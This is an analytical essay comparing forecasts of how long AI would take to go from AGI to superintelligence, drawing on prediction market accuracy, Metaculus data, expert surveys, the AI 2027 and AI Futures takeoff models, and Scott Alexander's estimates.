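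Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, treat a prediction market price as the probability of the outcome multiplied by a discount for delay. They describe a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, whose NO shares cost about $0.96 for months. That price could reflect a 4% chance of the Second Coming, but it could equally reflect traders who were sure of the answer and wanted to earn 4.2% for waiting. Among nearly certain contracts, the discount explained 48% to 88% of the tendency for prices to fall further below the actual outcomes as the wait grew.

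But correcting for the discount barely improved accuracy overall. The Brier score is the average squared error of a set of probabilities, so zero is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In Gebele and Matthes' sample, prices within 30 days of settlement scored 0.032 and prices more than 180 days away scored 0.107. The correction lowered the second score only to 0.106. Distant prices were less accurate mainly because the distant future is harder to predict.

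Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on some open positions. Maresca tested this in simulated markets with language models as traders, and found that interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy caused by moving the deadline from four days to two years. The bias was small to begin with, at 0.72 percentage points, compared with 4.7 to 10.9 in Page and Clemen's data. The simulated traders had the same information at both horizons, which isolates the effect of the wait but leaves out much of what makes real long-range forecasting hard. Interest at bond rates also doesn't help much if a trader would otherwise buy stocks. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024) estimates that even with the interest Interactive Brokers pays, a ten-year bet needs an edge of about 20% over traditional investments.

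Manifold's users can't invest mana in bonds, but mana held in a market about 2034 isn't available for one that resolves next month. They can sell early if other traders come to agree with them, though they may get a poor price in a thin market.

### Betting on the end of the world

In the comments on Manifold's *In which year will a majority of AI researchers concur*, a trader argued that someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone should bet on a date after 2040, because superintelligence arrives late in most of the futures where anyone survives to collect their winnings.

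This could considerably distort a market on the interval. A trader might think the interval is equally likely to be shorter or longer than a year, but that nobody will be alive to collect in 80% of the short cases and 20% of the long ones. A bet on a short interval would then pay out in 10% of all futures and a bet on a long one in 40%, so the trader should pay only $0.20 for a share in the short interval, despite giving it a 50% chance.

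Another trader replied that you can buy now and sell once other people become more worried, without waiting for the market to resolve. That works as long as somebody is willing to buy, but the last buyer has the same problem. Metaculus forecasters also have no reason to allow for futures without survivors, and they can't sell.

### How accurate have long-range forecasts been?

Metaculus has resolved very few long-range questions. The table shows Brier scores for its community prediction, with the number of questions in brackets. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum collected these scores when Metaculus had resolved only 46 yes/no questions about AI.

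| Time before resolution | All topics | AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.092 (1,710) | 0.198 (46) |
| 6 months | 0.127 (777) | 0.240 (21) |
| 1 year | 0.145 (334) | 0.254 (13) |
| 3 years | 0.133 (57) | 0.292 (1) |
| 5 years | 0.278 (8) | – |

A year ahead, the AI forecasts were slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Thirteen questions are too few to show that forecasters knew nothing, and samples of one or eight are too small to support any conclusion. Forecasters did better on questions answered with a number or a date, such as the interval questions. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* reports that the community's average error on AI questions of this kind was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a baseline forecast. On yes/no questions, it was 0.207, compared with 0.25.

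PredictionBook, an older forecasting site, has more long-range data, including 1,369 forecasts made over five years ahead. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* reports that these had better Brier scores than forecasts made less than a year ahead (0.140 against 0.162). This is probably because people asked easier questions about the distant future. Events also happened less often than forecasters expected, especially over long periods.

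Recently, by contrast, AI has progressed faster than most people forecast. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, with a computer-checked proof.

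Forecasts for a single year look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, close to the actual result of 40.7%, but forecasts for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, were 20 points too low. Todd notes that most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far.

### Why this record may not carry over

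Even if forecasters tend to underestimate AI, that is fairly weak evidence that the interval will be shorter than 28 months. Todd's forecasts were too low largely because it was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would continue, and by the end of the year that was much clearer. People forecasting benchmark scores can extend a trend and correct their forecasts every few months as new results arrive, but nobody has observed an interval between AGI and superintelligence.

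Progress on benchmarks doesn't always bring forecast AGI dates closer. Between July 2025 and autumn 2026, the Metaculus median for weak AGI moved four months later, from May to September 2027, even though AI was beating most forecasts.

Accuracy about dates may not help either, because the interval is the difference between two dates. A forecaster who expects both milestones three years too early still gets the interval exactly right. Another who dates AGI correctly but expects superintelligence a year too early gets the interval wrong by a year. That error is small for a date in the 2030s but large if the true interval is eighteen months.

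AI 2027 has one of the best records in Todd's comparison, with events moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. This is a reason to take its authors seriously. But Todd could check only the predictions that come before the scenario's intelligence explosion, so its forecast of a fast takeoff remains untested.

Even if an interval question resolved, it would provide only one data point. The 2026 community forecast has a median of 28.1 months. If a rival forecast had a median of six months and about half the spread on a logarithmic scale, an actual interval of five months would favour the rival by less than three to one. Forecasters could still reasonably disagree about which method was better.

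### Are the forecasts better than ignorance?

Some people think these forecasts contain no information. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that nobody has shown that crowds can predict anything over such long periods, least of all a new technology with no base rate (a record of how often or how quickly similar things have happened). On this view, even honest and careful forecasters can produce pure noise. Another commenter considered the AGI forecasts no better than a coin toss between two periods.

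Others replied that careful reasoning helps even without a base rate. One thought the Metaculus forecast was surely better than spreading the probability of AGI evenly over all future years. Another remembered dinner parties in late 2018 and early 2019 where people were already discussing whether AI that predicts text might grow into general intelligence. What followed surprised most of the world but not all of those people. This is evidence that foresight is possible, although people are more likely to remember the dinner parties where someone was right.

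It isn't obvious what someone with no information about the interval should forecast. A flat curve from one day to fifty years has a median of 25 years if it is flat in months, but only about four and a half months if it is flat on a logarithmic scale. Metaculus' Baseline score defines chance as a flat curve. Compared with the logarithmic one, a lognormal fit to the 2026 community forecast would beat chance if the interval were between about three months and 23 years. It would score highest, about 35 points, if the interval matched the fit's median.

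Forecasters could gain part of that advantage just by doubting that a machine could become superintelligent within days, without any insight into AI. The critics are right that nobody has demonstrated more skill than this at forecasting the interval. But forecasts can be informative without demonstrated accuracy, and forecasters can reason from the arguments about research speed and hardware. It seems fair to treat the community prediction as a summary of informed opinion, and to put little weight on the difference between, say, 20 and 40 months.

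### Questions that people could score sooner

The simplest fix would be an earlier closing date. The four-year improvement worth 1.1 points would have been worth about 17 on a question that ran from 2027 to 2035. But such a question would have to treat all intervals still running in 2035 the same, whether they would last eight years or eighty.

Metaculus has considered ranking people by the forecast they held when 10% of a question's lifetime had passed, so that they wouldn't need to keep updating. The superintelligent-AI question reaches that point in October 2034. The site also has a "spot" score based on forecasts at a single moment, but for this question that moment was 31 December 2021, the day after it opened.

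Forecasts of nearer milestones can be scored sooner. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, has answered questions about how AI will affect AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute designed these questions to examine the mechanism that some experts expect to cause an explosion in capabilities, according to its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A forecaster who repeatedly judged research speedups correctly would deserve more trust on takeoff. However, someone still has to decide which milestones predict the interval and how strongly, and that decision can't be checked because no takeoff has happened yet.

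Another approach is to score people against a later judgement instead of the final outcome. In one LEAP question, forecasters predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each of several scenarios in December 2030. A critic objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* that such answers aren't probabilities of the scenarios. Someone might give rapid progress a 30% chance and expect the whole panel to recognise it if it happened. The share choosing "rapid" would then be either 0% or 100%, and this person's median forecast would be 0%. The Forecasting Research Institute later revised its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

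Metaculus could avoid that confusion by scoring today's interval forecasts against the community prediction two years from now. Forecasters would get feedback while they still remembered their reasoning. But they would be predicting opinion, and a crowd that made the same mistake in 2026 and 2028 would score well.

Matched questions would probably be the most useful addition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a wave of LEAP in which panelists gave dates for AGI and returned to a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. The same panel could also forecast the date of superintelligence and the length of the interval, using the same definitions for every question. Contradictions between the forecasts would then be real, rather than a result of different people answering each question. Once AGI arrived,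 researchers could also give more weight to the interval forecasts of panelists who had dated it well, if they were willing to assume that those panelists also understood what would come next.

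## Do surveys and takeoff models give a similar interval?

Nobody can score the interval forecasts yet, but other methods offer a partial check. Takeoff models and individual estimates published since 2025 mostly give medians of one to four years, compared with 28.1 months on Metaculus. An expert survey from 2012–13 implies about twelve years. The forecasts use different start and end milestones, so some of the agreement and disagreement between them is accidental.

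### What experts expected in 2012–13

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of AI researchers and theorists. They invited about 550 people and received 170 responses. The interval they asked about runs from AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person to AI that greatly surpasses every human in most professions. Respondents had to assume that the first would exist at some point, then give the probability that the second would follow within two years and within thirty.

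The median answers were 10% and 75%. A lognormal curve through those two points has a median of about 12 years and quartiles of about 5 and 30 years. Its median is five times the Metaculus median.

The groups disagreed strongly. People who had attended conferences on AGI gave medians of 15% and 90%, while the most-cited AI authors gave 5% and 50%, an even chance of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI. The conference group supplied 72 of the 170 responses, partly because its members knew Müller and Bostrom, who had hosted them. The overall result therefore overrepresents people who were already working on AGI, and a more balanced sample would probably have given an even longer interval.

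Using the survey's median also exaggerates its difference from Metaculus, because Metaculus's merged curve is a weighted average of individual forecasts. The mean survey response was 19% for two years and 62% for thirty, while the newest Metaculus forecast implies about 47% and 85%. Metaculus forecasters are still much more confident in a fast takeoff, even though their interval starts at weak AGI, which is much easier to reach than AI that can do most people's jobs.

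Much of this difference may be due to the survey's age. In 2012–13, 48% of respondents thought cognitive science would be important for reaching human-level AI, while 40% thought the same of artificial neural networks, which now underlie every leading model. Respondents who misjudged how human-level AI would be reached could also have misjudged how soon superintelligence would follow.

Newer surveys are less informative about the interval. In the large survey of AI researchers, the median dates for machines that outperform humans at every task and for full automation of labour were 69 years apart. But neither milestone is superintelligence, and the gap is unstable. It was 104 years in a survey a year earlier, according to figures from Sarma and colleagues.

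The pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute is more relevant. Its median expert gave only a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029. In the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, an acceleration of that size would come early and be followed by further acceleration.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence in about a year

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide takeoff into three steps. For each step, they estimate how long people would need without AI's help, then divide that time by the speedup from AI (the progress multiplier).

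The starting point is a superhuman coder. With 5% of its computing power, a company could run thirty times as many copies of this AI as it has researchers, each doing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best coder. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the best researcher's whole job, again thirty times as fast and in as many copies. The third is a superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one. Superintelligence requires a similar lead in every cognitive field.

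For the first step, Kokotajlo and Lifland consider four cases:

- The first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher (15%), so the step takes no time.
- It lacks some research skills, but developers can teach them with new training tasks that need no extra computing power (25%). People alone would take about two years.
- The new training tasks need much more computing power (30%), so people would first have to find more efficient algorithms. This would take about five years.
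- The missing skills require a scientific advance, such as AI that learns from far less data (30%). This would also take about five years.

Excluding the first case, they summarise these possibilities as a median of four years. They also use this estimate to work out roughly how fast research gets harder, which helps them estimate the later steps.

The multiplier rises during each step. Suppose it rises by the same percentage with each unit of progress, from m₁ to m₂. A step that would take people T years then takes:

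T × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁) years

Using the median estimates gives:

| Step | Time for people alone | Multiplier | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

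The total is about ten months. The last step takes AI the least time, although it would take people by far the longest. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own simulation draws the human-only times from probability distributions and has a median of 13 months, which is longer than the simple total mainly because the distributions have long tails.

The simulation's 80% range runs from three months to more than seventy years, and for the last step alone, the human-only estimate ranges from 2.4 years to a million years. The Metaculus forecast of July 2025 was nearly as wide, with an 80% range of about two months to more than fifty years. Quoting AI 2027 as a forecast of a one-year takeoff leaves out most of the range it forecasts.

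In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast, Lifland says the human-only times are the method's biggest weakness. It is hard even to know how to ask researchers about them. A researcher may have a reasonable idea of how much slower work would go with a tenth of the computing power, but nobody has spent 95 years improving an AI that already surpasses every AI researcher.

### Does each doubling come faster than the last?

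After its AI 2027 forecast, the AI Futures Project built a more detailed model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It starts takeoff at an "automated coder", which can replace a project's entire coding staff. This is a lower bar than a superhuman coder. The model also lets computing power grow during takeoff, whereas the AI 2027 forecast held it fixed.

The new model separates coding from "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Faster coding soon leaves researchers waiting for computing power. Lifland recalled in the AXRP interview that, in the model, even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about fifteenfold. Better taste helps more because it makes each experiment more valuable.

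In a takeoff driven by taste alone, progress accelerates if improving taste raises research productivity faster than new ideas become harder to find. Suppose that making software ten times as efficient requires ten times as much accumulated research. If the gain also improves the AI's taste enough to make research 32 times as productive, the next tenfold gain takes about a third as long. If research becomes only 3.2 times as productive, the next gain takes about three times as long. Lifland uses M for the number of tenfold increases in research productivity that come from one tenfold gain in efficiency, and β for the number of tenfold increases in accumulated research needed to achieve that gain. Progress keeps accelerating if M is greater than β.

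The AI Futures Project also expresses this as the ratio of the length of each doubling in research speed to the length of the one before. In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model's median case, each takes 1.2 times as long when only taste improves. If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings take 13 months at a ratio of 0.7 and more than eight years at 1.2. Doublings get shorter in 38% of the new model's simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as fast as in AI 2027.

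Most of the change came from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves, which the group based on how fast AI had passed through the human range at other tasks. A ratio of 1.2 slows takeoff but doesn't stop it, because coding and computing power also improve. With Lifland's estimates, the model gives a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of an automated coder and a 43% chance within three years.

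Lifland's own forecast is faster than the model's, with a 30% chance that the interval is at most one year and a 60% chance that it is at most three. The main reason is that the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. The model's median interval is more than three years, while a lognormal curve through Lifland's two probabilities has a median of 2.1 years. Lifland's judgement about what the model omits therefore affects the final median at least as much as many of the model's details do.

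### How the forecasts changed in 2026

The group's forecast dates moved during 2026, but the expected length of takeoff changed much less. In January, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reported that Lifland's median date for an automated coder was about 1.5 years later than the model's, while Lifland's median for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 1.5 years earlier. Lifland's dates for the two milestones were therefore much closer together than the model's.

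In April, Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that both authors now expected both milestones about a year and a half sooner than they had before, mainly because AI was improving quickly at coding. The forecast gap between the milestones hardly changed. Evidence that AI is ahead of schedule can lead forecasters to expect an earlier takeoff without expecting a shorter one.

The AI Futures Project changed the takeoff part of the model in August. The forecast now includes the time it takes to train a new model with a better algorithm, since the algorithm doesn't make an AI more capable until then. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely and takeoff somewhat slower overall. Lifland also assumed that AI's research taste improves slightly faster, based on early results from a test of it, which speeds takeoff up.

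Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in August, made two further adjustments. Halstead capped the time between an automated coder and top-expert AI at two, five or ten years in three-quarters of the simulations, to allow for AI that speeds up chip production. A quarter of the simulations also had a six-month minimum, to allow for unforeseen delays. Halstead thinks that both very short and very long takeoffs are less likely than the model implies.

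Lifland gave the clearest recent figures in the AXRP interview, which came out in August but took place some months earlier. Lifland's median time from an automated coder to superintelligence was two years, with an 80th percentile of about ten. The median time from an automated coder to top-expert AI was 1.25 years, even though Lifland's median dates for those two milestones were three years apart. As with the Metaculus forecasts, the distributions have long tails, so the gap between the median dates differs from the median gap.

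Kokotajlo probably expects a faster takeoff. His median dates for an automated coder and top-expert AI were only about a year apart. He also uses 3 for the parameter that controls how quickly AI's taste improves, compared with Lifland's 2.3.

### Are the models reliable?

METR's Thomas Kwa objects that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and that changing one of them can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The group behind the model replied in effect with its August update, which added two more ways to estimate that date. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding, and the other extrapolates AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates. This agreement supports the forecast of when takeoff starts, but it doesn't make the forecast of how long takeoff lasts any more reliable.

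Kwa's simpler alternative has eight parameters and makes no assumptions about research taste. It also assumes that AI never fully automates research, which rules out the runaway acceleration that produces the fastest takeoffs. In most of its simulations, AI research output still rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. The contested assumptions about taste therefore matter most for a takeoff of months, while a takeoff of several years could happen without them if computing power keeps growing.

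A more basic objection is that research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, so AI that doubles the speed of research may not double the pace of progress for long. Lifland accepts this and admits that the AI 2027 model of when a superhuman coder would arrive overlooked it. The takeoff forecast is less vulnerable because it estimates how long humans alone would take starting from the same level of technology as the AI, and those estimates already include the growing difficulty. But if Kokotajlo and Lifland underestimated how much harder research gets, the estimates are too short.

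Computing power is the other main constraint. The AI Futures Project argues that AI with better research taste would waste fewer experiments, and that companies could switch to research that needs more labour and less computing power. How much this would help depends on how good AI's taste can become, and there is little evidence on that. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' taste on tasks with checkable answers. This makes human-level taste more plausible, but a takeoff of months requires taste to keep improving quickly until it is far beyond the human level.

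Kokotajlo considers the model the best available, but trusts it less on takeoff than on dates. He also questions its result that early takeoffs tend to be fast. Doublings shorten faster than in AI 2027 in 35% of the simulations with a superhuman coder in 2027, twice the share across all simulations. Kokotajlo suspects that later takeoffs might instead be faster, since they would begin with far more computing power. If the model is right that early AGI tends to mean a short interval, the Metaculus forecasts are harder to reconcile with each other.

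### Alexander's two gaps

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, published his quartiles in June 2026. He counts from when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields will follow within one year, a 50% chance within four years, and a 75% chance within ten. A different AI could meet this standard in each field. For AI that could produce a century's worth of technology in a year, his quartiles are 2, 10 and 50 years.

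Alexander's basic argument for the shorter gap is that AI has taken only a few years to go from worse than a child to expert in many fields, and the distance from expert to genius is smaller. In chess and Go, AI needed only a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone. These examples may be too favourable, because a program can play millions of games against itself and always find out who won, while a physicist may wait years to learn whether an idea was right. Alexander allows for this kind of difficulty, which is one reason his upper quartile is ten years.

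Alexander's forecast is not independent of the models, because he rewrote several drafts of AI 2027 and says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on dates. Between co-authors Lifland and Kokotajlo, he sides with Lifland, partly because he doesn't fully follow Kokotajlo's argument that a shortage of computing power won't slow progress in algorithms.

### The forecasts compared

The table gives the intervals in years. An asterisk marks a value from a fitted curve or interpolation.

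| Forecast | Start | End | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Chance within 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey, 2012–13 | AI does most jobs as well as a typical person | AI greatly surpasses everyone in most jobs | 5* | 12* | 30 | 10% |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | AI far beyond the best people at all cognitive tasks | – | 1.1 | – | Over 50% |
| Lifland, 2025–26 | Automated coder | AI far beyond the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks | 0.8* | 2 | 7* | 50% |
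| Alexander, June 2026 | AI can do 90% of knowledge work | AI beyond top geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 | 4 | 10 | 37%* |
| Alexander, June 2026 | AI can do 90% of knowledge work | AI can produce a century of technology in a year | 2 | 10 | 50 | 25% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Weak AGI | Superintelligent oracle | 0.4 | 1.9 | 13 | 51%* |
| Metaculus, 2026 | Weak AGI | AI matches the best people at any task | 0.7 | 2.3 | 9.8 | 47%* |

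Alexander's two rows start from the same milestone, but the median rises from four years to ten under a more demanding definition of superintelligence. The starting point also matters. The AI Futures Model gives a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of an automated coder. The chance of a takeoff about that fast is 38% when measured from a superhuman coder instead. Differences in definition could therefore easily account for a factor of two between the medians.

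Lifland's two years and the Metaculus median of 2.3 years are similar, but they cover different parts of takeoff. The Metaculus interval starts earlier, since weak AGI may be far from replacing a company's programmers. It probably also ends earlier, because its superintelligent AI only has to match the best people. Lifland's closest milestone to that is top-expert AI, with a median of 1.25 years after an automated coder. If weak AGI comes about a year before an automated coder, the two forecasts agree closely. If it comes three years before, Metaculus forecasters expect a considerably faster takeoff than Lifland does, unless they also expect weak AGI to be recognised late.

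The forecasts also treat deliberate delays differently. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI progress went as fast as technically feasible. Metaculus forecasters have to allow for laws, pauses and anything else that could lengthen the interval. Someone who expects a two-year takeoff without interference, but thinks governments will probably impose a long pause, could consistently give two years as their answer to the AI Futures Project's question and six years on Metaculus.

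Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement between forecasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and milestones, but their forecasts differ, largely because they disagree about how quickly AI's research taste will improve. The groups in the 2012–13 survey also answered identical questions, but one gave a 90% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI and another gave 50%.

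Alexander and the Metaculus forecasters probably disagree as well. The Metaculus interval starts at a much easier milestone than his, which should make it longer, but its median is more than a year and a half shorter. Its easier end point could explain some of the difference, although that end point also requires AI to master physical tasks, which Alexander's doesn't. A late official start date for weak AGI could explain the rest. If it doesn't, the Metaculus forecasters expect faster progress after AI reaches roughly human level than Alexander does.

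The agreement on long intervals is more striking, with upper quartiles between seven and ten years for Lifland, Alexander's shorter gap and the newest Metaculus forecast. But these three estimates aren't independent. AI 2027 reached many more readers than expected when it came out in April 2025, and some of them were probably Metaculus forecasters. The Metaculus median fell by about a year between November 2024 and July 2025. If AI 2027 caused that fall, which the timing doesn't prove, the forecasts are similar partly because of the scenario's influence.
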